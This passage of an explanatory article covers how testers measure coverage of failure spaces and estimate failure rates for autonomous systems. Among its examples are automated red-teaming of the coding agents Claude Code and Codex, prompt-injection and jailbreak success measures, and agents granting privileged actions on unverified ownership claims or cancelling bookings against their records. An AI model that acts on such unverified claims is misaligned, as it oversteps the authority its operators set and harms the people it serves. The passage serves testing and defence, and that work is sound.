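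The reward for unfamiliar paths used by Corso, Du and colleagues belongs in the second row. Training against many targets sets no rule, because it rewards a different attack only when a different target requires one.

For a physical system, paths are a reasonable choice because testers can inspect each one and judge its cause. For text, PIPETTE comes closest to identifying the cause, but it describes how the attack works rather than the weakness in the agent that lets it work. Two different strategies might exploit the same weakness, such as a tendency to trust anything that looks like the agent's own reasoning.

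Testers can check whether two failures share a cause by repairing one and seeing whether the other still happens. Running the search again may miss a failure that remains. In the hockey experiment, each of two runs found a strategy that the other did not. Replaying the old adversary may also miss it, because a slight change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make that adversary fail without removing the weakness. Fuchs and colleagues therefore have human playtesters try the old strategy against the repaired goalkeeper.

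## Measuring how much of the failure space has been covered

Two runs of the hockey search each found a way to score that the other missed, so there may be more that both missed. Coverage is the share of the failure space that testing has reached. Testers can count the failures they have found, but they do not know how many exist in total, so they cannot calculate coverage directly.

Software testers have the same problem with ordinary programs. They often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but some code is unreachable by any input, so the highest possible score is below 100% by an unknown amount. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) explains that no general method can decide whether a given piece of code is reachable. An efficient way to count the reachable pieces exactly would also solve the problem of verifying software.

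Testers measure coverage as a fraction of something they can count or estimate, such as the volume of possible scenarios or the number of categories on a list. The same search can score 100% on one of these measures and poorly on another.

### How evenly the tests fill the space of scenarios

Measures of input coverage depend only on how the tests spread over the possible disturbances, not on whether they find failures. Corso and colleagues describe several, including dispersion, which is the greatest distance from any possible scenario to the nearest test. Suppose a tester varies only when a pedestrian steps out, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The widest gap is between 0.3 and 0.9, and its midpoint is 0.3 from the nearest test, so the dispersion is 0.3. A fifth test at 0.6 would halve the dispersion to 0.15.

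A single gap decides the dispersion, and finding that gap is hard when there are many disturbances. Testers can instead average over a grid of n points spaced δ apart:

C = 1 − (1/n) Σ min(dⱼ, δ)/δ,

where dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. For the four tests above, a grid with a spacing of 0.25 gives a coverage of 52%, and a grid with a spacing of 0.1 gives 36%. The percentage means little unless the tester also reports the grid.

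Star discrepancy is the largest difference between the share of tests in a region and that region's share of the space, usually considering only regions that start at the origin. Suppose the space runs from 0 to 1 and three of four tests fall between 0 and 0.3. That region is 30% of the space but holds 75% of the tests, a difference of 0.45. If no other region starting at the origin has a larger difference, the coverage is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Four evenly spaced tests would have a coverage of 0.875.

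When each disturbance has only a few possible values, testers can count combinations. A scenario with five settings, such as weather and road type, and four possible values for each has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions. Sixteen well-chosen tests cover every pair of values. The same 16 tests cover only 160 of the 640 possible triples, so they would miss three-quarters of the failures that need three particular values at once.

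When disturbances unfold over time, the space is far too large for any of this. A million tests would cover practically none of the 10^50 possible runs in the earlier example. Testers therefore often measure coverage of the simulation's states instead. Corso and colleagues point out that the disturbances may be unable to produce many of the possible states, in which case coverage stays low and testing never ends. One remedy is to stop when each additional test adds little coverage. But coverage also stops growing when a search repeats itself, so an adversary that keeps finding the same crash would pass this check.

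Random tests spread evenly over the scenarios score well on all these measures of input coverage but find rare failures slowly. A trained adversary scores badly because it concentrates on the few scenarios where the system is weak. Input coverage is therefore more useful for identifying untested scenarios than for judging what a search has found.

### Filled cells in a grid

Category coverage is the share of cells in a grid that contain at least one successful attack. Yu and colleagues measured it for DACE, the method that rewards an attacker for spreading its attacks over 120 combinations of risk and style. In the last 15 steps of training, DACE's attacks fell into 106 of the 120 cells (88%), while attacks from MAGIC, the earlier self-play method, fell into 55 (46%).

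The share of filled cells counts a cell with one attack the same as a cell with a thousand. Entropy accounts for how the attacks are distributed across cells, and by that measure the two methods were much closer, at 3.457 for DACE and 3.382 for MAGIC. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally used cells that would have the same entropy. DACE's attacker was using the equivalent of about 32 equally used cells, and MAGIC's about 29. DACE reached many more cells, but it rarely used most of the additional ones. Its final archive was more balanced, with entries in all 120 cells and an entropy equivalent to about 74 equally used cells.

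That 100% refers to a grid that the researchers drew. They took their risks from an existing list of 14 but dropped two, sexual content and misuse of a code interpreter, so even a full grid contains no attacks of either kind. Each cell also describes a single-message attack, so the grid leaves out attacks spread over several messages. Yu and colleagues tested the trained chatbot with such attacks on 158 harmful requests, using ten strategies for each. At least one strategy worked on 79% of the requests, down from 95% before training, so the protection carried over only partly to these attacks.

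### Counting failure modes

The number of failure modes depends on how testers group the failures. Clustering algorithms join failures that are close together, so someone has to choose the maximum distance between neighbours. Suppose a car hits pedestrians at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11 metres past a junction. With a limit of 1.5 metres, there are two modes. With a limit of half a metre there are five, and with a limit of nine metres there is one. Testers can't tell from the positions alone which count is right.

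Distances between texts are even less reliable. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sorted 117 weaknesses of coding agents into eight families by how each one works, and measured the similarity of their written descriptions on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity was 0.281 for descriptions in the same family and 0.218 for descriptions in different families. Grouping the descriptions by similarity would probably not recover the families.

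Mao and colleagues instead record a cause that a later test could refute. Their system, made up of language-model agents, attacks the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in a loop:

1. One agent states why it expects the target to fail.
2. Another designs an attack based on that explanation.
3. The system runs the attack in a sandbox, where it can do no real damage.
4. A third agent compares the run with the explanation and marks it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

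The system writes the explanation before the attack, so it can't invent one afterwards to fit a success. Each record also includes the condition that makes the weakness possible and an observation that would count against the explanation. In one record, the target accepts a claim of ownership instead of checking credentials. The condition is that nothing else authorises the privileged action, and the explanation fails if the target verifies who the owner is. Eight tests supported this record and none contradicted it.

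A cause is included in the final count only if it has at least three confirmations, including at least one successful attack, and (confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) is at least 0.6. For example, a cause with three confirmations and one refutation scores 4/6 and is included, but a second refutation would lower its score to 4/7 and exclude it.

The 117 causes came from 18 settings, made by combining two agents, three underlying models and three sets of tasks. On average, a setting contained 3.56 of the eight families. Claimed authorisation, the family in the example above, appeared in 15 settings, while attacks framed as fiction appeared in two. A tester who searched only one setting would usually have seen fewer than half the families, although some of the others may not have been possible there.

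Engineers can also use a recorded cause to decide what to repair, and the repair then tests whether the attacks were grouped correctly. For each of the seven attack families that occurred on one set of tasks, Mao and colleagues wrote a single patch aimed at the family's enabling condition, then replayed its attacks. The success rate fell by an average of 36 percentage points. But two families, fictional framing and faked signals of trust, still succeeded about 33 points more often than the other five. Their patches may have been incomplete, or each family may contain more than one cause. Replaying recorded attacks can't rule out remaining weaknesses, as the repaired Go programs showed.

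The method still relies on a language model to check whether an explanation fits a run. The 117 causes also come from separate searches, so the same weakness may appear several times under different descriptions, and the number of distinct causes is probably lower.

### Testing the search on failures from elsewhere

If testers already know about some failures, they can measure recall, the share of those failures that the search finds. They may plant the failures themselves. If engineers insert 20 faults into a driving program and the adversary exposes 15, its recall is 75%. Suppose it also exposes 30 unplanted faults. If unplanted faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the program has about 30/0.75 = 40 of them, and about ten are still undiscovered. The assumption of equal difficulty is the weak point, because engineers plant the kinds of fault they can think of.

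Using failures from an independent source avoids this problem. In the hockey game, six of the adversaries' strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had found. To calculate recall, the researchers would also need to know how many of the playtesters' exploits the adversaries missed. For text, testers can get a graded version of recall by applying the Explainability Score to attacks from another source.

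Anthropic's comparison of Anvil, its automated attacker, with human red-teamers gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of attack both missed. The samples contained 48 kinds from people and 36 from Anvil, with 30 in common. Anvil therefore found 63% of the kinds that people found, and people found 83% of Anvil's. Biologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and their formula gives 48 × 36/30, or about 58 kinds in total. The two samples together had 54, which leaves about four that both missed. The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but people and Anvil probably both tend to find the easy kinds, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

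### Estimating what nobody has seen

A single search can also provide an estimate, without any planted or independent failures. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) deals with fuzzers, programs that test software by generating huge numbers of inputs. It compares software testing to a survey of insects in a rain forest, where an ecologist catches some species many times and others once, and has to judge from the catch how many species remain uncaught. The premise is that the rare species in the sample carry information about the missing ones, which are likely to be rarer still.

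Suppose testers collect 1,000 independent failures and sort them into 40 modes. They have seen 12 of these modes exactly once and six exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is the number of modes seen once divided by the number of failures:

f₁/n = 12/1,000 = 1.2%.

This estimates what *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) calls the missing mass, the chance that the next draw belongs to a species not yet in the sample.

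The estimate works because a failure removed from the 1,000 has a mode missing from the other 999 only if that mode occurred once, which is true of 12 failures. More generally, if mode i makes up a share pᵢ of all failures, the expected unseen share after n failures is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and the expected number of modes seen exactly once is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by n gives the first, except that the exponent is n − 1 instead of n, which hardly matters for a large sample.

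Chao's estimator addresses a different question, the number of modes that are missing:

f₁²/(2f₂) = 12²/(2 × 6) = 12,

where f₂ is the number of modes seen twice. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes this as a lower bound. The formula gives the right number, on average, if all modes are equally common, and too low a number otherwise. A thousand further modes that each cause one failure in a billion would almost certainly leave the sample, and therefore the estimate, unchanged.

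The testers have seen the modes behind about 98.8% of failures but, by Chao's estimate, at most 77% of the modes themselves (40 of at least 52). Both figures are uncertain. A common approximation for the standard error of the unseen share is √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂)/n, or about half a percentage point here, so the true unseen share could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.2%. Chao's estimate is even more sensitive to chance. It would rise from 12 missing modes to 18 if two of the modes seen twice had occurred a third time.

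Testers can use the Good–Toulmin estimate to decide whether to continue. If they multiply the sample by 1 + t, they should find about t f₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − … new modes, where f₃ is the number of modes seen three times. In the example, another 500 failures would reveal about 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 new modes, ignoring the smaller terms for modes seen three or more times. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* notes that the estimate performs well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable beyond that.

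All these numbers depend on how testers group failures into modes. If every attack with different wording is a separate mode, the 1,000 failures could be 1,000 modes seen once each, and the estimated unseen share is 100%. If testers sort the same failures into five broad types of harm, each of which occurs many times, the estimate is zero. Mao and colleagues count a cause only after three confirmations. This is sensible for building a reliable list, but it removes the causes seen once or twice, which are needed to estimate the unseen share.

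The formulas also assume that each failure belongs to one mode. But a single run might break several requirements, just as one test of a program runs many pieces of code. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test enters a long, unexplored part of a program and runs about a thousand new pieces. The Good–Turing estimate then jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, though a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the tests that contain at least one piece seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this correction reduced the median error to one-fifth of its previous value.

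### When the search learns from its own results

The 1,000 failures in the example were independent draws from a fixed distribution. The failures a learned adversary finds during training are not independent, and their distribution changes, because the adversary uses each result to choose its next attempts.

Many fuzzers adapt in a similar way. A greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it to make further inputs. Suppose a fault requires two unusual steps, each with a one-in-1,000 chance. At first, a test has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the fault. Once the fuzzer has found the first step, tests that build on it have a one-in-1,000 chance. The tester calculates the estimate from the earlier inputs, which came from a search that was far less likely to find the fault.

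In Böhme's 2018 tests, which ran a popular greybox fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months, the ecological estimators had fairly small errors that shrank as the fuzzer ran longer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially underestimated the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted risk. The paper calls the cause adaptive bias and proposes estimators that account for it.

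*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out experiments to test a simpler remedy. Other researchers had suggested waiting until the number of code elements seen once equals the number seen twice, by which time feedback should no longer help the fuzzer much. If 1,000 elements are all equally likely, this happens after about 2,000 inputs, with about 271 elements seen once, 271 seen twice and 135 unseen. From then on, the number seen once is an upper limit on the number unseen, but the proof of this requires equal probabilities. With ten common failure modes and a hundred that each occur once in a billion failures, the two counts would meet after about 20 failures, with all hundred rare modes still missing.

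The experiments compare a fuzzer's estimates when feedback is on and when it is off, and check them against artificial programs in which every element is reachable. In the 1,000-failure example, 12 modes seen once and six seen twice would not yet meet the rule.

With a learned adversary, the Good–Turing estimate can be too high or too low. Training makes some failures more likely, as in a greybox fuzzer, and mode collapse makes others almost disappear. Testers can avoid both effects by freezing the adversary after training and drawing a new set of failures from it, each from a fresh start. These draws are independent and come from a fixed policy, so the estimate is valid for that policy. Testers could also treat each complete training run as one draw, which captures differences between runs, but each draw then takes much more computation.

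### Whose failures the estimate describes

Even when the draws are independent, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share applies only to the process that produced them. In the hockey experiment, the forwards trained without the exclusion rule learned only two strategies, and each occurred at least nine times. Because no strategy occurred just once, the estimated unseen share is zero, yet the run with the exclusion rule found eight others. Another forward trained in the same way would probably learn one of the same two strategies, as the estimate implies, but the estimate can't be used to predict what a differently trained forward or a human player might do.

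The 1.2% unseen share also covers only the failures that one adversary produces. It doesn't measure the share of failures in real use or the chance that the system will fail. An adversary might direct 1% of its attempts at a failure that accounts for half of all real accidents. Mode collapse makes this worse, because an adversary that always uses one attack has an unseen share close to zero.

Testers need situations drawn from real use to make claims about real use. *Blind-Spot Mass* adapts the Good–Turing approach to systems that rely on machine learning. It sets a minimum number of examples, τ, and estimates how much of the system's future use will fall into situations with fewer than τ examples. The estimate includes situations that testers have seen once or twice as well as those they have never seen. It doesn't measure how often the system will fail, because the system may handle an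 unfamiliar situation well.

### Choosing tests to increase coverage

A coverage measure can also help choose the next test. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use one this way in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, where tests of the real system are expensive but a cheaper substitute is available. For example, they tested a four-legged robot, using a simulation as the substitute.

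Their method groups the scenarios already tested into clusters and looks for new ones that lie far from every cluster or between two of them. It then predicts how badly the real system would do in each by combining the substitute's results with a model trained on the real tests so far. From the scenarios where it predicts failure, it picks a varied batch to run on the real system. The researchers measure coverage by the average distance between the scenarios in which the system failed.

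A robot experiment compared the method with a rival that also uses simulations requiring little compute. Each method was allowed 30 tests on the robot, the first ten of them random. A test counted as a failure if the robot's average error in following the commanded velocity was more than 0.7. About 60% of the new method's tests were failures, against 50% of the rival's. Errors reached 1.0 or more in 20% of the new method's tests and none of the rival's. Each method had only two runs, so the difference between 60% and 50% could easily be chance. In simulated driving, with 170 tests and four runs, the method found more failures than its rivals and spread them more widely. Across all the tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and the other methods.

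Another experiment, on detecting vehicles in road footage, shows what each part of the method contributes. It used a synthetic copy of the same roads as the substitute.

| Version of the method | Share of tests that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24% | 0.78 |
| Seeks new scenarios only | 11% | 0.91 |
| Does not seek new scenarios | 30% | 0.60 |
| Does not seek new scenarios or vary the batch | 32% | 0.48 |

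The version with the highest coverage found the fewest failures, and the one with the lowest coverage found the most, so neither measure alone is enough to rank the four versions. The complete method is a compromise, and whether it is the best depends on how much a tester values a new failure over a repeated one. Its rate of more severe failures was 3%, against 1% or 2% for the others, but this difference is too small to determine which version is best.

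Average distance can also give a higher coverage score to two failures found twice each than to four different ones. Suppose scenarios lie on a line from 0 to 1. Two failures at 0 and two at 1 have an average squared distance of 0.67, while four failures spaced evenly along the line have only 0.37. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a description of scenarios in which distance is meaningful. For the driving task, that description is a list of 384 numbers, and two scenarios can be far apart in it without differing in any way that affects the car.

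*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) uses a simpler measure for customer-service agents, the number of tasks on which the agent fails at least once. Testers usually have a language model play the customer and run each conversation repeatedly from the beginning. Most runs repeat the same greetings and identity checks, and the simulated customer tends to cooperate, so the agent rarely faces an awkward reply late in a conversation.

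DIVERT saves the complete state of the conversation before each customer message. A language model picks the point where a different message from the customer would change the agent's behaviour most. It writes three alternatives that serve the customer's original purpose, and the program resumes the conversation with the one least similar to the original. In one example, a customer without proof of insurance wanted to cancel a booking, and the agent correctly passed the case to a person. In the new branch, the customer gave an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the booking although its records showed no insurance.

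Nakash and colleagues compared the methods on airline, retail and telecom tasks, with 12 conversations per task. Averaged over the three services, 12 complete conversations exposed failures in 78 tasks, while eight complete conversations and four branches exposed failures in 81. The branches helped only because the replies were different. When the simulated customer just carried on from the chosen point, the count fell to 75.

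The airline results show why repetition alone is inefficient. Four complete conversations per task exposed failures in 40 tasks, and six exposed no more. Two complete conversations and four branches exposed failures in 43, a modest gain of three tasks, while using slightly fewer tokens than six complete conversations.

The count treats one fault that affects 40 tasks as 40 failures, and two faults in the same task as one failure. Some of the recorded failures may also not have been caused by the agent, because the simulated customers made mistakes. In the airline tests, a language model judged that 25% of the branched messages and 28% of the ordinary ones departed from the customer's purpose.

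### Unknown scenarios in road-vehicle standards

ISO 21448, an international standard for cars published in 2022, deals directly with failures that nobody has thought of. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though no component has broken. A typical case is a camera that works as designed but can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun.

The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not hazardous. Developers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk. They must also provide evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low. To do so, they set acceptance criteria and derive validation targets, such as a distance to drive without a certain kind of event. Randomised simulation and long road tests can contribute evidence. Developers must also keep watching for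 new hazards after the vehicle goes on sale.

A learned adversary helps by making unknown scenarios known. But ISO 21448 does not prescribe a universal coverage percentage, and counting the scenarios an adversary has found would not meet the standard's requirement for unknown scenarios. That requirement concerns risk on real roads, so one unknown scenario that occurs every day matters more than a thousand that almost never occur.

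### What testers can claim

Suppose the 1,000 failures came from a frozen adversary that could write up to 200 words in one email and query the agent 50 times before each attack, and the testers grouped the failures by the repair each needed. They could then report that they found 40 modes, that about 1.2% of further failures from this adversary would belong to undiscovered modes, and that there are probably at least 12 such modes. Another team could repeat the work and check the numbers.

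The testers can't claim to have covered 98.8% of the ways to attack the agent, because an attacker who can also edit web pages has a larger failure space, and one with 5,000 queries may find modes that this adversary would never produce. If the testers group the failures differently, they will get a different count from the same runs. Once engineers have repaired some of the 40 modes, the testers need a newly trained adversary and a new sample, because both estimates describe the old agent.

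## Estimating how often the system will fail

A frozen adversary gives testers a fair sample of the failures it causes, but its success rate doesn't measure how often a car will crash in ordinary traffic, because the adversary chooses hard scenarios. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to test a self-driving car. The car crashed in about one in 310 drives through the hostile traffic but only one in 6.3 million through ordinary simulated traffic, so the raw rate was too high by a factor of about 20,000.

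Testers can use importance sampling to estimate the system's failure rate in ordinary use from the adversarial runs. To do this, they need to know how much more often the adversary produced each scenario than ordinary use would.

### Weighting each failure by its real probability

Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in normal operation, and q(x) the probability that the adversary produces it. The failure probability is the sum of p(x) over every scenario in which the system fails. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

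P_fail = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)].

The last expression is the average value of p(x)/q(x) when scenarios come from q and every pass counts as zero. Testers therefore run n scenarios from the adversary, add up the weights, p(x)/q(x), of the runs that failed, and divide by n. If the adversary makes a failure a thousand times more common than in real use, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every failure that can happen in real use.

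In the three-step example, disturbances of size 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the system fails if they total 3 or more. Suppose a sampler draws each size with probability 1/3. All 27 paths are then equally likely, and 17 of them fail, which gives a raw failure rate of 63%. Since q is 1/27 for every path, each weight is 27 times p.

| Sizes, in any order | Number of orders | Probability of each in real use | Weight | Share of the estimate |
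|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 6 | 0.00081 | 0.0219 | 0.004860 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.000729 | 0.0197 | 0.000729 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 3 | 0.00009 | 0.0024 | 0.000270 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 0.000081 | 0.0022 | 0.000243 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 3 | 0.000009 | 0.0002 | 0.000027 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 0.000001 |

The last column adds up to 0.00613, the true failure probability. Reducing the standard error to 10% of that probability takes about 220 of these runs, compared with about 16,200 ordinary ones.

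The ideal q would produce only failures, in their true proportions. Every weight would equal P_fail, so a single run would be enough to find it. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing P_fail, but designers can try to approximate it. An adversary that looks only for the most likely failure is a poor approximation. If it always returns the same ordering of 0, 1 and 2, every run has a weight of 0.00081, so the estimate is 87% too low and does not vary between runs.

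### What a missed failure mode does to the estimate

A much better sampler can still underestimate the failure probability if it never tries a path that leads to failure. Suppose it never draws the path with three disturbances of size 1, and draws the other 26 paths equally often. Its estimate converges on 0.00540, about 12% too low. After 10,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.0052 to 0.0056, which excludes the true value, and further runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The interval doesn't reflect the error because it depends on how much the observed weights vary, and the missing path contributes no weight.

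In principle, a check is whether the weights of all runs, including passes, average 1. Here they average 0.99927, but the weights vary so much that it would take about 100 million runs to distinguish this average from 1.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a common safeguard, mixing the adversarial scenarios with some from normal operation. If 10% of the runs come from p, no weight can exceed 10, and the estimate is again right on average. But the three mild disturbances would appear only about once in 13,700 runs. About 93% of testers who made 1,000 runs would never see them, and their estimates would still average 12% too low. For the other testers, a single appearance would add 0.01 to the estimate, making it more than twice the true value.

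Delecki and colleagues found a similar error when testing a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but one method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates averaged 54% too low but varied little over ten trials. Ordinary random sampling had the same 50,000 runs per trial, enough to expect about one failure, and its estimates varied widely. A tester who repeated both methods would probably have trusted the one-sided method because its estimates were more consistent.

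In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) train several samplers together and reward them for staying apart. Testers don't have to specify the number of failure modes in advance, but the samplers still have to find each mode before they can cover it.

### Learning where to sample, from 2018 to 2024

A good agent fails so rarely that a sampler has almost no failures to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gets around this by using versions of the agent from earlier in its training, which fail more often. The researchers trained a network on those failures to predict which situations were dangerous, and then tested the finished agent mainly in those situations.

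They tried this on a simulated humanoid and a simulated car, and reported that it found failures and estimated failure rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing. Estimating the rate is harder than finding a failure, because the predictor must give enough weight to every dangerous situation instead of being right about just one. If the finished agent has a weakness that its predecessors lacked, the predictor may rate situations that expose it as safe, and the estimate will probably be too low.

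Feng and colleagues trained the traffic around the car. The other vehicles nearly always drove as people do in recorded traffic, but at chosen moments a neural network set the probability that one would make a hostile move, such as cutting in. The network was rewarded for reducing the variance of the weighted estimate, not for causing as many crashes as possible.

Most moments on the road contain no information about crashes. In a preliminary experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a network only to cause crashes. They removed 99.3% of the time steps from the training data and kept those where a crash was possible. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data learned almost nothing.

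On a simulated two-lane highway, the method needed about 91,000 drives of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Ordinary traffic would have required 190 million, so the method was about 2,100 times faster. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary drives, and the method's weighted results matched them on the overall crash rate, types of crash and speeds at impact. For trips of 25 kilometres, the method was about 940 times faster.

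Another version of the training shows why such a check matters. When the network learned from traffic it generated itself, the final estimate of the crash rate was too low, even though the rise in crashes during training had looked like progress.

The largest speed-ups come from two test tracks, where a real car drove among simulated vehicles. The estimate of its crash rate settled to within 30% after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary testing would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests, so the method was more than 100,000 times faster. But nobody could run that many tests on a track, so these crash-rate estimates lack the independent check that the simulated ones had. A type of crash that the hostile traffic rarely caused could easily be missing from so few tests.

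Bayesian safety validation, which Moss and colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed for systems that are expensive to run. It fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts whether the system will fail in an untested situation and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round adds tests of three kinds:

- where the surrogate is most uncertain
- along the predicted boundary between passing and failing
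- inside the predicted failure region, in proportion to p(x).

The first two kinds favour likely situations at first and spread out later. Importance sampling then runs on the surrogate, which takes almost no compute. Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, varying the aircraft's distance and angle of approach. They reported that the results were supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US Federal Aviation Administration. If the surrogate classes a small failure region as safe because no test fell inside it, the estimate leaves that region out.

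Two inputs are easy to map, but a run with 200 time steps has far too many. In 2024, Delecki and colleagues had a network choose each disturbance from the current state s, as adaptive stress testing does. The weight of a whole run is then a product over its steps:

w = [p(x₁ | s₁)/q(x₁ | s₁)] × [p(x₂ | s₂)/q(x₂ | s₂)] × …

Training makes q resemble the real distribution of failures and heavily penalises q for giving a likely failure too little probability. The table shows the average error over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

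| Method | Pendulum | Car at a crosswalk | Aircraft avoiding another | F-16 avoiding the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | −39% | +15% | +30% | +39% |
| Same disturbance distribution in every state | −54% | −22% | −18% | +63% |
| Earlier reinforcement-learning sampler | −41% | −26% | −91% | −91% |
| Delecki and colleagues' method | −4% | −2% | −5% | +6% |

The "true" failure rates came from ten million random runs, which produced only about 200 to 660 failures per system, so the rates are uncertain by 4% to 7%. The new method's average errors are therefore about as small as this experiment could measure. The reinforcement-learning sampler underestimated the failure rate in all four systems, and did so consistently in the aircraft test.

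### Trucks and language models in 2026

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while errors distort the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors. It collided in 94.6% of 300 runs with errors chosen by adaptive stress testing, and in 3.1% with errors from a diffusion model trained to produce varied failures.

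Neither percentage is the truck's failure rate. By the 3/n rule, the random runs show that the rate is below about 0.15% under the assumed model of sensor errors. The diffusion model would be the better starting point for a weighted estimate, even though it looks like the weaker adversary, because its collisions were more varied and far more probable under that error model.

Importance sampling has also been applied to language models in cases where p is clearly defined. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic problems with interchangeable names and numbers, about 100,000 versions of each, and defined p as choosing every version equally often. The errors were concentrated in a few versions. In one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. A sampler that learned to favour such values needed up to 156 times fewer model calls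 than uniform sampling. With it, they also found failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% for two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on the same problem.

The sampler needs some examples of failures before it can learn. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures, so their results don't show how the sampler performs on the rarest errors. Another limitation is that real users don't choose questions uniformly from a template.

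A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, and here p is known exactly because the model assigns a probability to every token it writes. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) alter the model's parameters to make a chosen event common. They then weight each of the altered model's outputs by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

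They tested the method on two small models and more than 300 events, most of which were the appearance of a particular token. For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting training. The estimates are still rough. Those made with 128 samples from the smaller model were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability 95% of the time.

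Yang and colleagues point out that the observed weights cannot guarantee coverage of unseen outputs. Their method also takes the prompt as given, so it could estimate how often an agent would delete a database after a particular request, but not how often users would make that request.

### When the model of normal conditions is wrong

Drawing more samples does not correct an error in p. If disturbances of size 2 really occur in 2% of steps instead of 1%, the failure probability in the three-step example is 0.0120, nearly double the estimate. Failures often come from rare disturbances, for which testers have the least data. Small errors also multiply over a long run. If p understates the probability of each of 50 disturbances by 5%, it understates the probability of the whole path by a factor of 13.

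Testers can at least check how much an estimate depends on p without running the simulator again. They keep the same runs and the same q, and recalculate the weights with a different p. This works well for moderate changes, but if the new p favours scenarios that the adversary rarely tried, a few very large weights will dominate the estimate.

Warner and colleagues avoid measuring real sensor errors by setting p as an upper limit. They assume errors as large as a safety specification would allow, and argue that a sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe. But they model the error at each step as independent, whereas a real sensor might misplace a vehicle in the same direction for several seconds. Such an error could be more dangerous than the ones they model, even if it stayed within the limit at every step.

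Feng and colleagues modelled how other vehicles move on several kinds of road, but did not model the weather. Their estimate therefore excludes crashes that depend on heavy rain, even if such crashes are common in real use.

### Attackers have no natural frequency

There is no agreed p for deliberate attacks on a language-model agent. Even a complete record of past attacks would not provide one, because attackers switch to other attacks once developers block a common one. The drivers in Feng and colleagues' data had no such reason to change their behaviour.

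The chance of an incident is the chance that somebody attacks multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. Testers can estimate only the chance of success, and only for a specified attacker, so they report the share of scenarios in which that attacker succeeds within a set limit, usually on attempts or queries. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calls one such measure Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts works.

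If aᵢ is the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario i, and the attempts are independent, the expected share of m scenarios broken within K attempts is

S(K) = (1/m) Σ [1 − (1 − aᵢ)^K].

How the chance of failure varies across scenarios matters as much as its average. Suppose one agent fails 1% of the time in every scenario, and another fails 10% of the time in a tenth of them and never in the rest. Both fail in 1% of attempts on average, but an attacker who tries each scenario 100 times will make the first agent fail at least once in about 63% of scenarios and the second in only about 10%.

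Ignoring the budget can make a comparison meaningless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published result in which one method of getting forbidden answers succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. The first method could choose the best of 392 replies to each request, while the second got only one reply. A request that works only 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

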